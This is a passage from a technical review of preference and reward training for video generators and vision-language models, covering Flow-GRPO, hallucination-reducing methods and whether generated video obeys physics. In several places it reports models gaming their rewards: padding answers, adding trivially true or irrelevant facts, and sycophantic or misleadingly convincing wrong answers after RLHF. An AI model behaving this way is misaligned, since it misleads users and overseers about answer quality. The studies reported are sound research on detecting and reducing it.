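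The gains look more modest on VBench, a separate automatic benchmark. On VBench's prompts, VideoReward rated the constant-β model's visual quality higher 93% of the time, but VBench's own quality score fell slightly, from 84.37 to 84.19, while its score for matching the prompt rose from 78.46 to 80.26. The quality score also covers consistency and movement, so it is not a direct check on VideoReward's visual score, but it does not show the large improvement that the win rate suggests. With β(1 − t)², VBench's quality score fell to 81.52, which supports the choice of a constant β.

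The team also had people compare the Flow-DPO model with the original on the VideoGen-Eval prompts. Two annotators reviewed each sample, and a third settled any disagreement. Both models started from the same random noise, so neither could benefit from a lucky starting point. Liu and colleagues report that the human judgements confirmed the improvement. This is better evidence than automatic scores that people liked the results, but it covers only the Flow-DPO model and the original, so the ranking of the other training methods still depends on automatic scores.

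### Why GRPO needs a random sampler

GRPO, the other method now common for flow models, learns from clips that the generator makes during training. For each prompt, the generator produces a group of clips, and a reward model scores them. Each clip then receives an advantage, which measures how far its reward lies above or below the group's average:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

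Suppose four videos of a glass falling off a table receive rewards of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. Their mean is 0.55 and their standard deviation is 0.25, so their advantages are −1.4, −0.2, +0.2 and +1.4. Training makes the steps that produced the last two videos more likely and those that produced the first two less likely, with the strongest changes for the first and last.

The advantages depend only on comparisons within the group. If the rewards were 0.52, 0.55, 0.56 and 0.59, the four advantages would be the same, although the differences between the rewards would be a tenth as large. If the glass falls wrongly in all four videos, training still reinforces the one with the highest score. If the reward model barely distinguishes the four, small errors in its scores can determine which video training reinforces.

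To apply these advantages, developers divide the probability of each denoising step under the current model by its probability under the model that generated the clip, then multiply this ratio by the advantage. A limit on the ratio prevents one group of clips from changing the model too much, and a KL penalty keeps the model close to the original. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) describes the limit and the penalty as GRPO's two stabilisers.

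A flow model normally has no such randomness in its steps, so the starting noise determines every later step. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), by much of the team behind Flow-DPO, gives two reasons why training does not work without this randomness. The probabilities in the ratio take a great deal of computation, and the generator explores too little because only different starting noise can give a different result.

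Their solution is to replace the deterministic sampler, an ordinary differential equation (ODE), with a random one, a stochastic differential equation (SDE). For a step of size h towards the clean clip, the new rule is

x_(t−h) = x_t − h · v − h · (s²/2t) · n + s · √h · ε

The first two terms are the usual step. The quantity n = x_t + (1 − t) · v is the network's estimate of the original noise, and the third term removes a little more of it. The last term adds fresh random noise, ε, in an amount set by s. The extra removal compensates for the added noise, so the clips as a whole have the same distribution at each noise level as before, although individual clips follow different paths.

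The pixel from the first section has a value of 0.2 halfway between noise and clip, and a velocity of −1.2. With a step size of 0.1, the ordinary sampler always moves it to 0.32. With the noise setting that Liu and colleagues chose, the random sampler draws the next value from a bell curve centred on 0.34 with a standard deviation of 0.22. Four clips that start from the same noise can now turn out differently, and each step has a probability that is easy to calculate.

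DanceGRPO, which Xue and colleagues published the same year, also makes this conversion. *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects in Flow-Based GRPO* (2026) explains that the random sampler gets its variety from every step as well as from the starting noise. *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) instead keeps the deterministic sampler, which is more efficient.

A remaining weakness is that every step in generating a clip receives the same advantage. If a video of a falling glass scores well, the step that determined the glass's path gets the same credit as the step that sharpened the curtains. Several variants from 2026 try to divide the credit more accurately. Others, such as *AdaGRPO* (2026), keep the same basic objective and adapt the training to what the model can already do.

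### What Flow-GRPO gained and what it cost

Liu and colleagues tested Flow-GRPO on still images, using Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an openly available generator. In one task, prompts specified the numbers, colours and positions of objects, as in "a photo of four giraffes". An object detector checked the images, so the reward was verifiable, meaning that a fixed rule computed the score. Training raised accuracy on GenEval, the benchmark for this task, from 63% to 95%. On a second task, writing given words on a sign, it raised accuracy from 59% to 92%.

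After training with two to four objects, the generator was asked for five or six and drew the right number in 48% of cases, compared with 13% before training. This suggests that the generator learned something about counting from the reward that applies beyond its training examples.

The KL penalty largely preserved image quality, which the reward did not measure. GenEval accuracy reached 95% with or without the penalty, but a separate image-quality score fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without it and only to 4.01 with it. With the penalty, the model took longer to train to that accuracy.

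The team also trained with PickScore, the general preference reward built from users' choices. With this reward, leaving out the penalty did not lower the automatic quality scores, perhaps because they measure much the same things as PickScore. But the images converged on a single style, and different starting noise gave nearly identical pictures. A reward that scores one image at a time cannot detect this, since each picture can look excellent by itself. With the penalty, the images stayed varied, and PickScore was only slightly lower, at 23.31 instead of 23.41.

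The team made training more than four times as fast by using ten denoising steps instead of the forty used in testing. The ten-step images had blurred details and shifted colours, but training still worked because GRPO only has to rank images within a group, and all of them had the same faults. It is less clear that the shortcut is harmless for video, because blur could hide the motion errors that a reward is supposed to detect.

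Flow-GRPO also beat supervised fine-tuning, reward-weighted regression and DPO on two of the tasks. The second-best method was online DPO, which regularly replaces its training pairs with new ones from the current model, so the pairs reflect the faults the generator makes now. Liu and colleagues note that the developers of SkyReels-V2, a video generator released in 2025, also found online DPO better than training on a fixed set of pairs.

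Several teams report using preference training on the video generators they released, including SkyReels-V2 and Kandinsky 5.0. Other researchers apply it to models after release, as Du and colleagues did with Wan 2.1, an open generator with 14 billion parameters that animates a starting image.

### Steering a clip while it forms

All the methods so far change the generator's weights. Liu and colleagues also developed Flow-NRG, which leaves them alone and applies the reward each time the generator makes a clip. At every denoising step except the first, it replaces the predicted velocity v with

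v − w · t/(1 − t) · ∇r(x_t)

The term ∇r(x_t) is the change to the noisy clip that would raise its reward fastest. Because generation subtracts the velocity, this adjustment moves the clip in that direction. The weight w sets the strength of the adjustment. The factor t/(1 − t) is 9 at t = 0.9, when the clip is mostly noise, but only 0.11 at t = 0.1, so the reward has most influence early in generation.

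An ordinary reward model is little use at that stage because it was trained on finished clips. The team therefore built a small one from the first layers of the video generator and trained it on preference pairs with noise added to both clips. They assumed that the preferred clip is still better when both are equally noisy. In a test on difficult prompts, guidance from this model improved motion quality in 75% of comparisons. Guidance from a reward model trained on clean clips improved it in only 39%, which is worse than no guidance.

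Users can choose how much weight to give each part of the reward without retraining anything. The next table shows the win rates against the unguided generator on the VideoGen-Eval prompts.

| Weights for visual quality, motion and text | Visual quality | Motion quality | Match with the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 61% | 46% | 70% |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 67% | 64% | 61% |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 86% | 93% | 27% |

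When the reward counts only visual quality and motion, the generator's clips score much better on both but usually match the prompt less well than before. The result is close to the 28% that Flow-DPO reached with β(1 − t)², even though only Flow-DPO retrains the generator. In both cases, a quality with little or no influence on the final result declined while other scores rose. Physical plausibility could decline in the same way, because it is only part of VideoReward's motion score.

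## Does preference training make vision-language models describe images correctly?

People judging text do not always prefer the true answer. They often favour answers that are confident, long or in line with what the user already believes. A model that learns to agree with users is called sycophantic. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) reported that people, and reward models trained on their choices, sometimes preferred a well-written answer that repeated the user's mistake to a correct one. Human judges also miss errors. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that preference training made a model's wrong answers more convincing to people with limited time, but did not make the model better at answering the questions.

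*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results. The team trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, by rewarding it according to another language model's ratings of the overall quality of each answer, from 0 to 10. The share of false claims in long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%, although wrong answers to short factual questions fell slightly. In one example, correcting a factual error in an answer raised its rating by only 0.1. The model that rated the answers stood in for people and, like them, favored detail over accuracy.

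Descriptions of images should be easier to judge, because an annotator can check them against the picture. But the reward model trained on the annotator's judgments also has to use the picture, because a fluent description of a kitchen that includes a fridge sounds right whether or not the photograph shows one.

### Giving the reward model captions

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, applied RLHF to LLaVA, an open VLM. They collected 10,000 human comparisons for about $3,000. They asked crowdworkers to choose the response with fewer hallucinations and to consider helpfulness only if the two were tied, so the labels mainly reflect accuracy rather than overall preference.

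Even so, the reward model sometimes failed to detect hallucinations. The team had built it from the same VLM whose mistakes it was supposed to catch, so it was just as weak at interpreting images. If the VLM mistakes a shadow for a dog, a reward model built from it may well make the same mistake.

Their solution, Fact-RLHF, gives the reward model written facts about the image. For photographs from COCO, a large collection of labelled pictures, the facts are five captions written by people. For some questions that need outside knowledge, they are written explanations of the answer. The reward model receives this text both when it learns from the preference pairs and when it scores new answers. The VLM being trained sees only the image and the question, so it has to learn to give answers that agree with the captions without seeing them.

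Fact-RLHF also adds two fixed rules. One penalises wrong answers to yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions whose answers are known. The other penalises length, because RLHF tends to make answers longer, and longer answers about images tend to contain more hallucinations.

To measure the effect, Sun and colleagues wrote MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 questions that had made an earlier LLaVA model hallucinate. One asks for the gender of the person riding a motorcycle, but the motorcycle is parked with nobody on it. GPT-4, which could only read text at the time, compared each answer with a human-written one and a list of things in the image, then rated it from 0 to 6. The next table shows these ratings beside scores on LLaVA-Bench, where GPT-4 rates the general quality of answers.

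| Version of the seven-billion-parameter model | General quality (LLaVA-Bench) | Freedom from hallucination (MMHal-Bench) |
|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA | 81.0 | 1.3 |
| After supervised training on human-labelled data | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| The same, then ordinary RLHF | 93.4 | 1.8 |
| The same, then Fact-RLHF | 94.1 | 2.1 |

Ordinary RLHF raised the general score by seven points but didn't change the hallucination score. Sun and colleagues explain that the model had learned to get higher rewards by giving longer answers instead of more accurate ones. Fact-RLHF improved both scores. This comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of the captions, but the penalties for wrong answers and for length changed at the same time, so the captions may not account for all of the improvement. The 0.3 gain in the hallucination score is also smaller than the 0.5 gain from supervised training, and short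 or evasive answers can score well on MMHal-Bench.

### Correcting the false words

A ranking of two long answers gives little information about which words were wrong. For example, one description may count the people in a room correctly but put the clock on the wrong wall, while another places the clock correctly but miscounts the people. Annotators may disagree about which is better, and the model can't learn from either choice how to write a description with no errors.

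*RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) asked annotators to rewrite the false parts of a model's answers. It gathered about 1,400 corrected answers, averaging 64 words and 2.65 corrections each. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers. Each corrected answer forms a preference pair with its original. The two differ only where the original was wrong, so tone and layout cannot explain why one is better.

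The team trained on these pairs with a variant of DPO that gives the corrected words more weight. Ordinary DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. The variant replaces that sum with

(1/N) · [ Σ log p(unchanged tokens) + γ · Σ log p(corrected tokens) ]

Here N is the number of unchanged tokens plus γ times the number of corrected ones, and the team set γ to 5. In a 60-token answer with ten corrected tokens, those ten carry half the total weight instead of a sixth. Dividing by N stops longer answers from gaining an advantage.

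Yu and colleagues applied the method to a VLM called Muffin. On Object HalBench, which compares the objects in a description with a full list of labelled objects in the photograph, the share of descriptions with at least one invented object fell from 50.5% to 12.2%, a relative fall of 75.8%. They also built MHumanEval, in which people read 146 answers and mark every kind of hallucination. The share of answers with an invented object fell from 33.6% to 21.9%, a relative fall of 34.8%. The paper's abstract presents 34.8% as the fall in the hallucination rate, but that figure covers only objects. The share of answers with any type of hallucination fell from 74.7% to 55.5%, a relative fall of 26%.

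Half of the total fall came from training Muffin on VQAv2, a large set of questions about images with human answers, which by itself lowered the overall rate to 65.1%. This training did not reduce invented objects, so the improvement there came from the rest of the method, chiefly the corrections. The extra weight on corrected words mattered less, since ordinary DPO on the same pairs reached 57.5%, about three answers out of 146 worse than with the weighting.

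Yu and colleagues also compared corrections with rankings by training their model on 2,200 of the ranked pairs that Sun's team had collected, instead of their own data. Training on only 200 corrected answers gave a similar hallucination rate. Both sets of annotators had looked for hallucinations, so corrections probably work better because they locate the error more precisely.

VLMs often claim to see objects that are typical of a scene but missing from the image. Training on corrections also made this error less common. Yu and colleagues measured how often models invented the ten most common living-room objects. LLaVA-1.5's rate was 25.2% across all images and 41.8% in images of living rooms. The model trained on corrections had rates of 5.5% and 8.0%.

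In the same tests, a model could score well on general quality and still describe images inaccurately. Sun's model scored 111.4 on the complex reasoning part of LLaVA-Bench, higher than GPT-4V at 106.7, but human readers found hallucinations in 72.6% of its answers on MHumanEval, compared with 45.9% for GPT-4V. The other open model, which was trained on corrections, had a lower reasoning score than Sun's, 91.6, but also a lower hallucination rate, 55.5%.

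### Scoring each sentence

Annotators can also mark errors without correcting them. For *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2024) had annotators label each part of the sentences in 16,000 image descriptions written by InstructBLIP, another VLM. The labels were accurate, inaccurate and "analysis", which meant subjective comment, such as describing a street's mood as lively.

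The team trained reward models to predict these labels for each sentence. A two-class version, which counted analysis as accurate, was right 79.2% of the time but gave very high scores to subjective comments. A VLM trained on that reward could have raised its score by describing the image less and commenting more on its mood. The team therefore used a three-class version to choose between descriptions.

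InstructBLIP wrote 64 descriptions of each image, and the reward model picked the best. People then checked the results on 50 images and measured the share of words that were accurate, excluding analysis. Accuracy rose from 71% to 87%, but was 53% when the worst description was picked instead, so the reward model's scores tracked accuracy over a wide range. The reward model also helped with descriptions by VLMs that had supplied none of its training data. Choosing the best of 16 raised accuracy from 80.5% to 83.4% for LLaVA and from 47.6% to 70.7% for mPLUG-Owl.

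Writing 64 descriptions to keep one is slow, so Gunjal and colleagues also trained InstructBLIP directly on the labels. Their variant of DPO makes accurate segments more probable and inaccurate ones less probable, without needing pairs. Accuracy reached 83% when training ignored analysis, but only 70% when it treated analysis as an error. The team suspect that InstructBLIP usually ended its descriptions with analysis, and that once training discouraged this, the model kept writing when it had nothing accurate left to add. The trained model's descriptions were also slightly more generic, which the team's measure of accuracy does not penalise.

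### Where the evidence comes from

These three methods used captions, corrections or labelled sentences to give the model or its reward specific evidence about the picture. Ordinary RLHF on LLaVA also had human labels about hallucination, but the reward model processed images too poorly to learn much of the information in them, so asking annotators the right question is not enough.

Chen and colleagues found a similar contrast in text. Besides the general judge, they tested a reward based on checking each answer against web pages retrieved for its prompt. A language model compares the answer with the most relevant passages, and the reward is 1 if it finds no contradictions and 0 if it finds any. With this reward, false claims in long answers fell from 61.9% to 37.5%, and wrong answers to short questions fell from 60.6% to 27.6%.

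Most of the gain came from leaving out false statements. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the model learned to admit 55% of the time that it did not know the answer. Such an answer earns the full reward because it contradicts nothing. The model could therefore exploit the reward by saying little, and when the KL penalty was too weak, it gave very short, uninformative answers.

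The team also tried a reward that gave partial credit according to the share of claims the pages supported. It reduced false claims almost as much, to 40.6%, but the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, dropped from 54.7 to 42.2, whereas the all-or-nothing reward kept it at 53.9. The model had learned to hack the partial-credit reward by adding irrelevant facts and making vague statements that were trivially true.

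One result suggests that this evidence need not come from outside the model. In *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models*, Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2024) had LLaVA-1.5 generate two answers for each image and select the better one, without any supplied captions or corrections. They then trained the model on its own selections and measured hallucination with CHAIR, which counts how many captions mention an object not in the photograph. For the smaller of two versions, the share of such captions fell from 48.8% to 24.0%, compared with 29.7% after training on the RLHF-V corrections and 38.7% after training on the human rankings from Sun's team.

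The comparison somewhat favours the model's own judgements, because they covered about 13,000 prompts, while the original RLHF-V data had 1,400 corrections. Brevity is unlikely to explain all of the improvement. Captions that mention fewer objects have fewer chances to be wrong, but the share of mentioned objects that were invented also fell, from 14.9% to 6.7%. A more plausible explanation is that LLaVA-1.5 receives the image as input when it judges two descriptions, and that choosing the more accurate one is easier than writing an accurate description.

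Adding separate evidence about the image still improved the result. Zhou and colleagues' own method scores each sentence by combining its match to the image, as measured by CLIP, with the probability the VLM gave it. The image match gets nine times as much weight as the probability. This method reduced the share of captions with invented objects to 21.0%. For the larger version of LLaVA-1.5, the share fell from 48.3% to 37.0% with self-judgement and to 28.0% with the combined score. On a general test of answers about images, self-judgement lowered the scores of both versions, while the combined score raised them.

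The feedback therefore has to depend on what is in the image, but it doesn't have to come from people. A VLM can provide this feedback itself when it detects the relevant detail, but it can't correct a mistake that it makes both when describing the image and when judging the description.

### Can reward models tell a correct answer from a likeable one?

Reducing hallucination has since become a central aim of preference data for VLMs, according to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), a survey of models that combine text with images and other media. The early datasets are still used. For example, *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) uses the RLHF-V corrections to train newer models such as Qwen2.5-VL-3B. But much of today's training relies on reward models and VLM judges, so researchers have built benchmarks to test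 whether these choose the right answer.

*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) comes closest to separating correctness from preference. For general questions and long captions, three annotators marked each of two answers as correct or incorrect, then said which was better. Pairs with only one correct answer became correctness pairs, and those with both answers correct or both incorrect became preference pairs. The benchmark has 623 of these correctness pairs and 654 of these preference pairs, among 5,211 items that also cover knowledge, reasoning and safety. The best models tested as judges in early 2025, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, matched the benchmark's label on 72% of all items.

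*Omni-Reward* (2025) reports the percentage of pairs on which each of five open models made the same judgment as the annotators. Guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Correctness pairs | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-90B-Vision | 60.0 | 68.4 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 57.8 | 65.8 |
| Aria | 59.5 | 63.5 |
| Molmo-7B | 56.8 | 59.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 53.3 | 55.2 |

All five models were better at predicting which answer people liked than which was correct. For the two Llama models, the gap is about eight points, which is too large to be explained by chance with this many pairs. For Molmo and LLaVA, the gap is small enough that chance could explain it. The preference pairs and correctness pairs contain different answers, so the correctness pairs may have been harder. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the table doesn't show how large the gap is for the VLMs of late 2026.

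Another benchmark, *VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024), contains 1,250 pairs of answers, of which 749 test whether a judge notices a hallucination, meaning a false statement about an image. People checked the labels and removed pairs in which both answers were correct and differed only in style. GPT-4o chose the better answer in 65.4% of all pairs. Qwen2-VL-72B, a large open model, did so in 58.0% of the pairs that test reasoning but only 32.8% of the hallucination pairs, which is well below chance.

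The team conclude that judges fail mainly at seeing, not at reasoning, but the way they chose the pairs weakens this conclusion. They kept only hallucination pairs that four small VLMs had all misjudged, and did not filter the reasoning pairs this way. Low scores on the hallucination pairs were therefore likely from the start, especially for judges related to those four models. The result does show that a much larger model can fail on the same pairs as small ones.

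Newer reward models do much better on these pairs. *Learning What Matters* (2026) reports that Skywork-VL-Reward, which has only seven billion parameters, does best on hallucination, getting 79.8% of those pairs right, compared with 65.8% of the general pairs and 60.9% of the reasoning pairs. Part of the improvement may come from overlap with training data, because the hallucination pairs come from public preference datasets, including RLHF-V, that developers also use for training.

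A third benchmark, MM-RLHF-RewardBench, has a stricter measure, which gives a judge credit for a prompt only if it ranks every pair of answers to that prompt correctly (*DT2IT-MRM*, 2026). If a prompt has three pairs and a judge has an independent 80% chance of ranking each one correctly, it gets credit for only 51% of such prompts. But the benchmark has only 170 items, so small differences between judges' scores mean little.

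### Does a better score on a benchmark make a better reward?

Developers use these benchmarks to choose a reward for training, assuming that the reward with the highest score will produce the best VLM. VL-RewardBench provides some support for this assumption. When judges picked the best of several answers to exam questions about images, those with higher benchmark scores also picked more correct answers, with a correlation above 0.9. But the test covered only exam questions with known answers, and the judges only selected among finished answers, so no VLM was trained on their scores.

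Evidence from October 2026 suggests the opposite for hallucination. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small scoring networks on top of a VLM whose weights stayed fixed. Instead of human labels, they used answers that a program had altered to make them worse. Two networks trained on separate halves of those answers tied on a reward benchmark but differed by 6.4 points in judging hallucinations.

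The team then retrained the reward model on answers from the VLM they wanted to improve, labelled by an automatic verifier. Using the retrained model cut hallucination in the VLM's captions by 5.1 points on CHAIR, but it scored lower than the original on every reward benchmark, so choosing by benchmark rank would have meant rejecting it. Its scores probably fell because the benchmarks contain other models' answers, while the new training data contained this VLM's own mistakes.

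### From images to video

The hallucination experiments described above all used still images. Descriptions of video also include claims about order, speed and cause. For example, "The man picks up his keys and then shuts the door" may name every object correctly, but it is false if he shut the door first. Object HalBench and CHAIR would not detect this error because they check only which objects a description mentions, so a reward based on them would not correct it.

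Researchers have begun to test reward models on answers about videos. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes VideoRewardBench, which covers perception, knowledge, reasoning and safety in these answers. In VideoGen-RewardBench, the reward model compares generated clips instead. An answer about a real video can be checked against the footage, but there is no recording of real events to check a generated clip against. VLM judges also often miss physical errors in generated clips, so a reward for generated video needs some other standard for what should have happened.

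## Why should a generated video obey the laws of physics?

The physical accuracy a generated video needs depends on its use. A film audience may never notice that an actor's fingers sink slightly into a cup, but a robot that learns from the same clip may learn a false rule about how to hold things.

### Robots and vehicles that learn from generated video

Recordings of robots at work are scarce, so developers supplement them with generated video. A second network estimates which movements would take the robot from one frame to the next. Developers then train the robot's policy, the program that chooses its actions, on the video and the estimated movements.

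Contact errors matter most here, such as the hand that passes through a cup in an example from *ReWorld* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). If the cup rises anyway, the estimated movements contain no working grip, and a robot that copies them will drop the cup or knock it over. *Physion-Eval* (2026) finds that generators' physical failures cluster where objects touch, deform or break. Ma, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence*, trace the mismatch between generators and robots' needs to the generators' original purpose of content creation, which puts looks and creativity ahead of physical realism.

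For vehicles, speeds and stopping distances matter most. A car that brakes from 50 km/h at 7 metres per second squared needs about 14 metres to stop. If generated clips show cars braking at 10 metres per second squared, the distance is under 10 metres, and a driving system that learned from them would brake about four metres too late. Crashes are an obvious use for generated video because people don't want to stage many real ones. But according to *A Physics-Grounded Benchmark for Multi-Agent Dynamics in World Models* (2026), generated collisions still show objects passing through obstacles and changing speed in ways that violate conservation of momentum, even in clips with high scores for appearance. Some crash generators avoid the problem by taking every object's path as an input and generating only the picture, so the motion is only as realistic as the paths they are given.

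*What about gravity in video generation?* (Le, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that unphysical clips give a learning system inconsistent signals and stop it from coping with the real world. *Exploring the Evolution of Physics Cognition in Video Generation* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also warns of harm to robotics and driving. Both papers give such harm as a reason to work on the problem, but neither measured it.

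*WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring this. It tested 14 models that predict what a two-armed robot would see as it handles objects. The researchers scored the clips on 16 measures of video quality, then used the models in three ways. First, they added generated data to a policy's training and recorded how much the policy improved. Second, they had the policy act inside the generated video and compared its success rate with that in a conventional simulator. This detects a generator that lets bad grasps succeed, because policies then succeed more often in the video than in the simulator. Third, they had the model plan the robot's actions itself. Models that produced better-looking video were not reliably more useful in these tasks.

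But the 14 models differ in many ways, so the gap could come from poor control, blurred detail or bad physics. The evidence that physical errors harm a policy is therefore still mostly indirect. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) describes RoboWM-Bench, which checks the physics more directly by extracting the actions from a generated video and executing them. A direct test of the harm would train two copies of one policy on clips that differ only in whether the contacts are physically possible.

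### Planners that try out actions in video

A robot can also use generated video while it works. *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system in which a planner proposes several action sequences, a generator produces a video of what each would lead to, and the planner carries out the one with the best predicted result. The planner then observes the real scene and plans again.

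Prediction errors do harm here when they lead the planner to rank the plans wrongly. If every predicted future is slightly blurred, the best plan may still rank first, but if the generator shows a plate surviving a fall, the planner may choose the plan that drops it. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) points out that errors can also build up over a long prediction. A generator that gets each contact right 95% of the time would get a sequence of ten contacts entirely right only about 60% of the time, if the errors are independent. Frequent replanning limits this buildup, but it can't undo damage such as a broken plate.

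Imperfect video still helped in Zhang and colleagues' tests. In one task, a simulated robot had to move around a building to identify a partly hidden object. A vision-language model working alone succeeded in 50.3% of attempts and took 6.2 steps on average. With videos from Runway Gen4, a commercial generator, it succeeded in 64.8% and took 4.1 steps. They also found that how closely a video followed the proposed action mattered more than its visual quality. But moving through a building mainly requires the generator to get the layout right, so the task is a weak test of gravity and collisions, which matter more in the robot-arm tasks that the team also included.

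### Games, teaching and film

In a game, consistency matters more than realism. Players can get used to weak gravity, but they can't learn to play a game in which gravity changes between jumps or a wall blocks them only sometimes.

In teaching, the most harmful errors are the ones that look right. *Principia* (2026), a set of physics tests for video models, includes a solid and a hollow cylinder rolling side by side. The solid one should arrive first because less of its mass is far from the axis. A smooth, attractive clip in which the hollow one arrives first would teach the opposite, and students who are still learning the rule are the least likely to notice the mistake.

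The case for strict physics is weakest in film. A mistake matters only if viewers notice it and mind, and the usual remedy is to generate another take. A general preference reward therefore measures roughly the right thing for this use.

### Will more data and larger models be enough?

When OpenAI presented Sora, it called scaling up video generators "a promising path towards building general purpose simulators of the physical world". The argument is that a model has to learn how things move in order to predict video well, so a large enough network trained on enough video should learn physics too. Supporters can point to a clip mentioned in *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025), in which Google's Veo 3 shows a basketball bouncing downstairs with convincing gravity and momentum. But one good clip can't show whether the model has learned a physical law or is imitating bouncing balls from its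 training videos.

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, designed experiments to tell these apart. They used a two-dimensional simulator to make videos of coloured balls in three situations: a ball rolling at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, and a ball thrown sideways and falling. They trained generators from scratch on 30,000, 300,000 or 3 million of these videos. Each generator received the first three frames of a video, which are enough to work out the speeds, and produced the rest. A program then located the balls in each generated frame and compared their speeds with the correct ones.

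Larger models trained on more videos made smaller errors when the balls' speeds and sizes were within the training range. For a ball at constant speed, the average error fell from 0.022 with the smallest model and dataset to 0.012 with a model 14 times larger and 100 times as many videos. Even a perfect video has an error of 0.010 when measured this way, so the larger model had almost no room to improve.

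Outside the training range, the larger model's error was 0.427, about 36 times its error within the range. More data did not reliably reduce the error. As a medium-sized model's training set grew, its error fell from 0.433 to 0.328, then rose to 0.358. An even larger model, with 456 million parameters, did no better at constant-speed motion.

Further tests suggest that the generators were copying the most similar training video rather than continuing the motion they were shown. Kang and colleagues trained one only on videos of fast balls, then gave it the opening frames of a video of a slow ball. The generated ball tended to speed up. When they added mirror images of the training videos, a slow ball sometimes turned round and rolled backwards, which the laws of motion don't allow.

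The generator also matched new inputs to training examples mostly by appearance. When trained on red balls and blue squares and then given a blue ball, it turned the ball into a blue square, and the team found no exception in 1,400 such tests. Colour had the most influence, followed by size, speed and shape. Describing the starting state in words did not help, and the team report on the project page that it made errors outside the training range considerably worse.

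Another experiment gives more support to scaling. The team used scenes in which four of eight kinds of object, such as balls, bars and jars, fall and collide with a red ball. They kept ten of the 70 possible combinations for testing. When the model was trained on six combinations, people judged 67% of its videos of new combinations physically implausible. With 30 the figure was 18%, and with 60 it was 10%. It was 24% for a smaller model trained on all 60, so model size also helped. Kang and colleagues conclude that developers should collect more varied combinations, not just more video. That is plausible, but the number of videos also grew tenfold, from 600,000 to 6 million, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from the effect of quantity.

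These models were tiny compared with current generators, which can have 14 billion parameters and learn from real footage, so the results can't rule out that enough scale would produce a general law. They do show that near-perfect video within the training range is not evidence that a model has learned one. They also suggest where scale should be enough in practice. The small models did well on speeds they had never seen if the training data contained both slower and faster ones and the gap between them was not too wide. Most everyday requests probably fall between examples in web video in the same way. This is less likely for a rare crash or an unfamiliar robot gripper, where errors do the most harm.

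### Newer evidence on scale

*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) finds the same pattern in still images. Generators drew objects at the requested size 100% of the time when that size was in the training data, 96.8% when it fell between training sizes, and only 51.5% when it fell outside their range. Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 images made no clear difference. In *Principia*, larger versions of Qwen and Gemini scored slightly lower than smaller ones on physics tests, although these models produce text, not video.

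Later evidence gives less support to Kang and colleagues' optimistic result on combinations. *Apple-π* (2026) reports that current video models handle scenes governed by a single law better than scenes in which one law takes over from another. When a ball falls and hits a block, for example, it should enter the collision at the speed it reached in the fall, but the models often fail to preserve that speed. They also do worse on real scenes than on simulated ones that obey the same laws.

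Other results suggest that the kind of training matters more than size. Zhang and colleagues trained two generators further on videos paired with actions and used each in the hidden-object task, this time with a simple rule-based planner. The planner alone succeeded in 39.0% of attempts, compared with 60.6% with the 1.5-billion-parameter generator and 63.0% with the 14-billion-parameter one. *PhysVid* (2026) adds physics information to the generator's input and claims videos that look more physically plausible than those from a Wan model over eight times larger, but the claim rests on examples selected for the paper.

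A generator may contain physical information that its videos don't reflect, which complicates the dispute. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) ran three generators backwards, from finished clip to noise, on real and simulated clips, some showing possible events and others impossible ones. At each step they recorded the network's internal activity and trained a linear classifier to tell from it whether the event was possible. The classifier was right 81% of the time on average for the smallest generator, which has 1.3 billion parameters, and 71% for V-JEPA 2, a latent world model that learns by predicting an encoded summary of missing or future video. With the compressed clips that the generators take as input, it was right only 50% of the time, no better than guessing, so the information arises inside the generator.

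This offers some hope for physics rewards, since training may be able to build on something the generator already has. But Esmati and colleagues caution that reading a signal out of a network does not show that it represents physical laws. It is probably also easier to recognise an impossible event in a finished clip than to produce a possible one.

None of these comparisons varies only the size of a large video generator, so they don't settle what scale alone can do. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes current generators as capturing regularities correlated with physics but not enforcing its laws. It leaves open whether a model can learn physics from video alone or must also act on the world and observe the results.

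### Magic, cartoons and requests for the impossible

Much of what people want from a video generator is deliberately unreal. In cartoons, a character who runs off a cliff hangs in the air, looks down, and only then falls. A reward that favours constant acceleration would score this clip lower than one in which the character drops at once, even though that ruins the joke. Le and colleagues' reward for correct motion would do this, because it is calculated from the movement in the clip without using the prompt. They apply it to simple falling, throwing and sliding, where this causes no trouble. But the generator uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on ordinary falls could also change how it handles a flying carpet.

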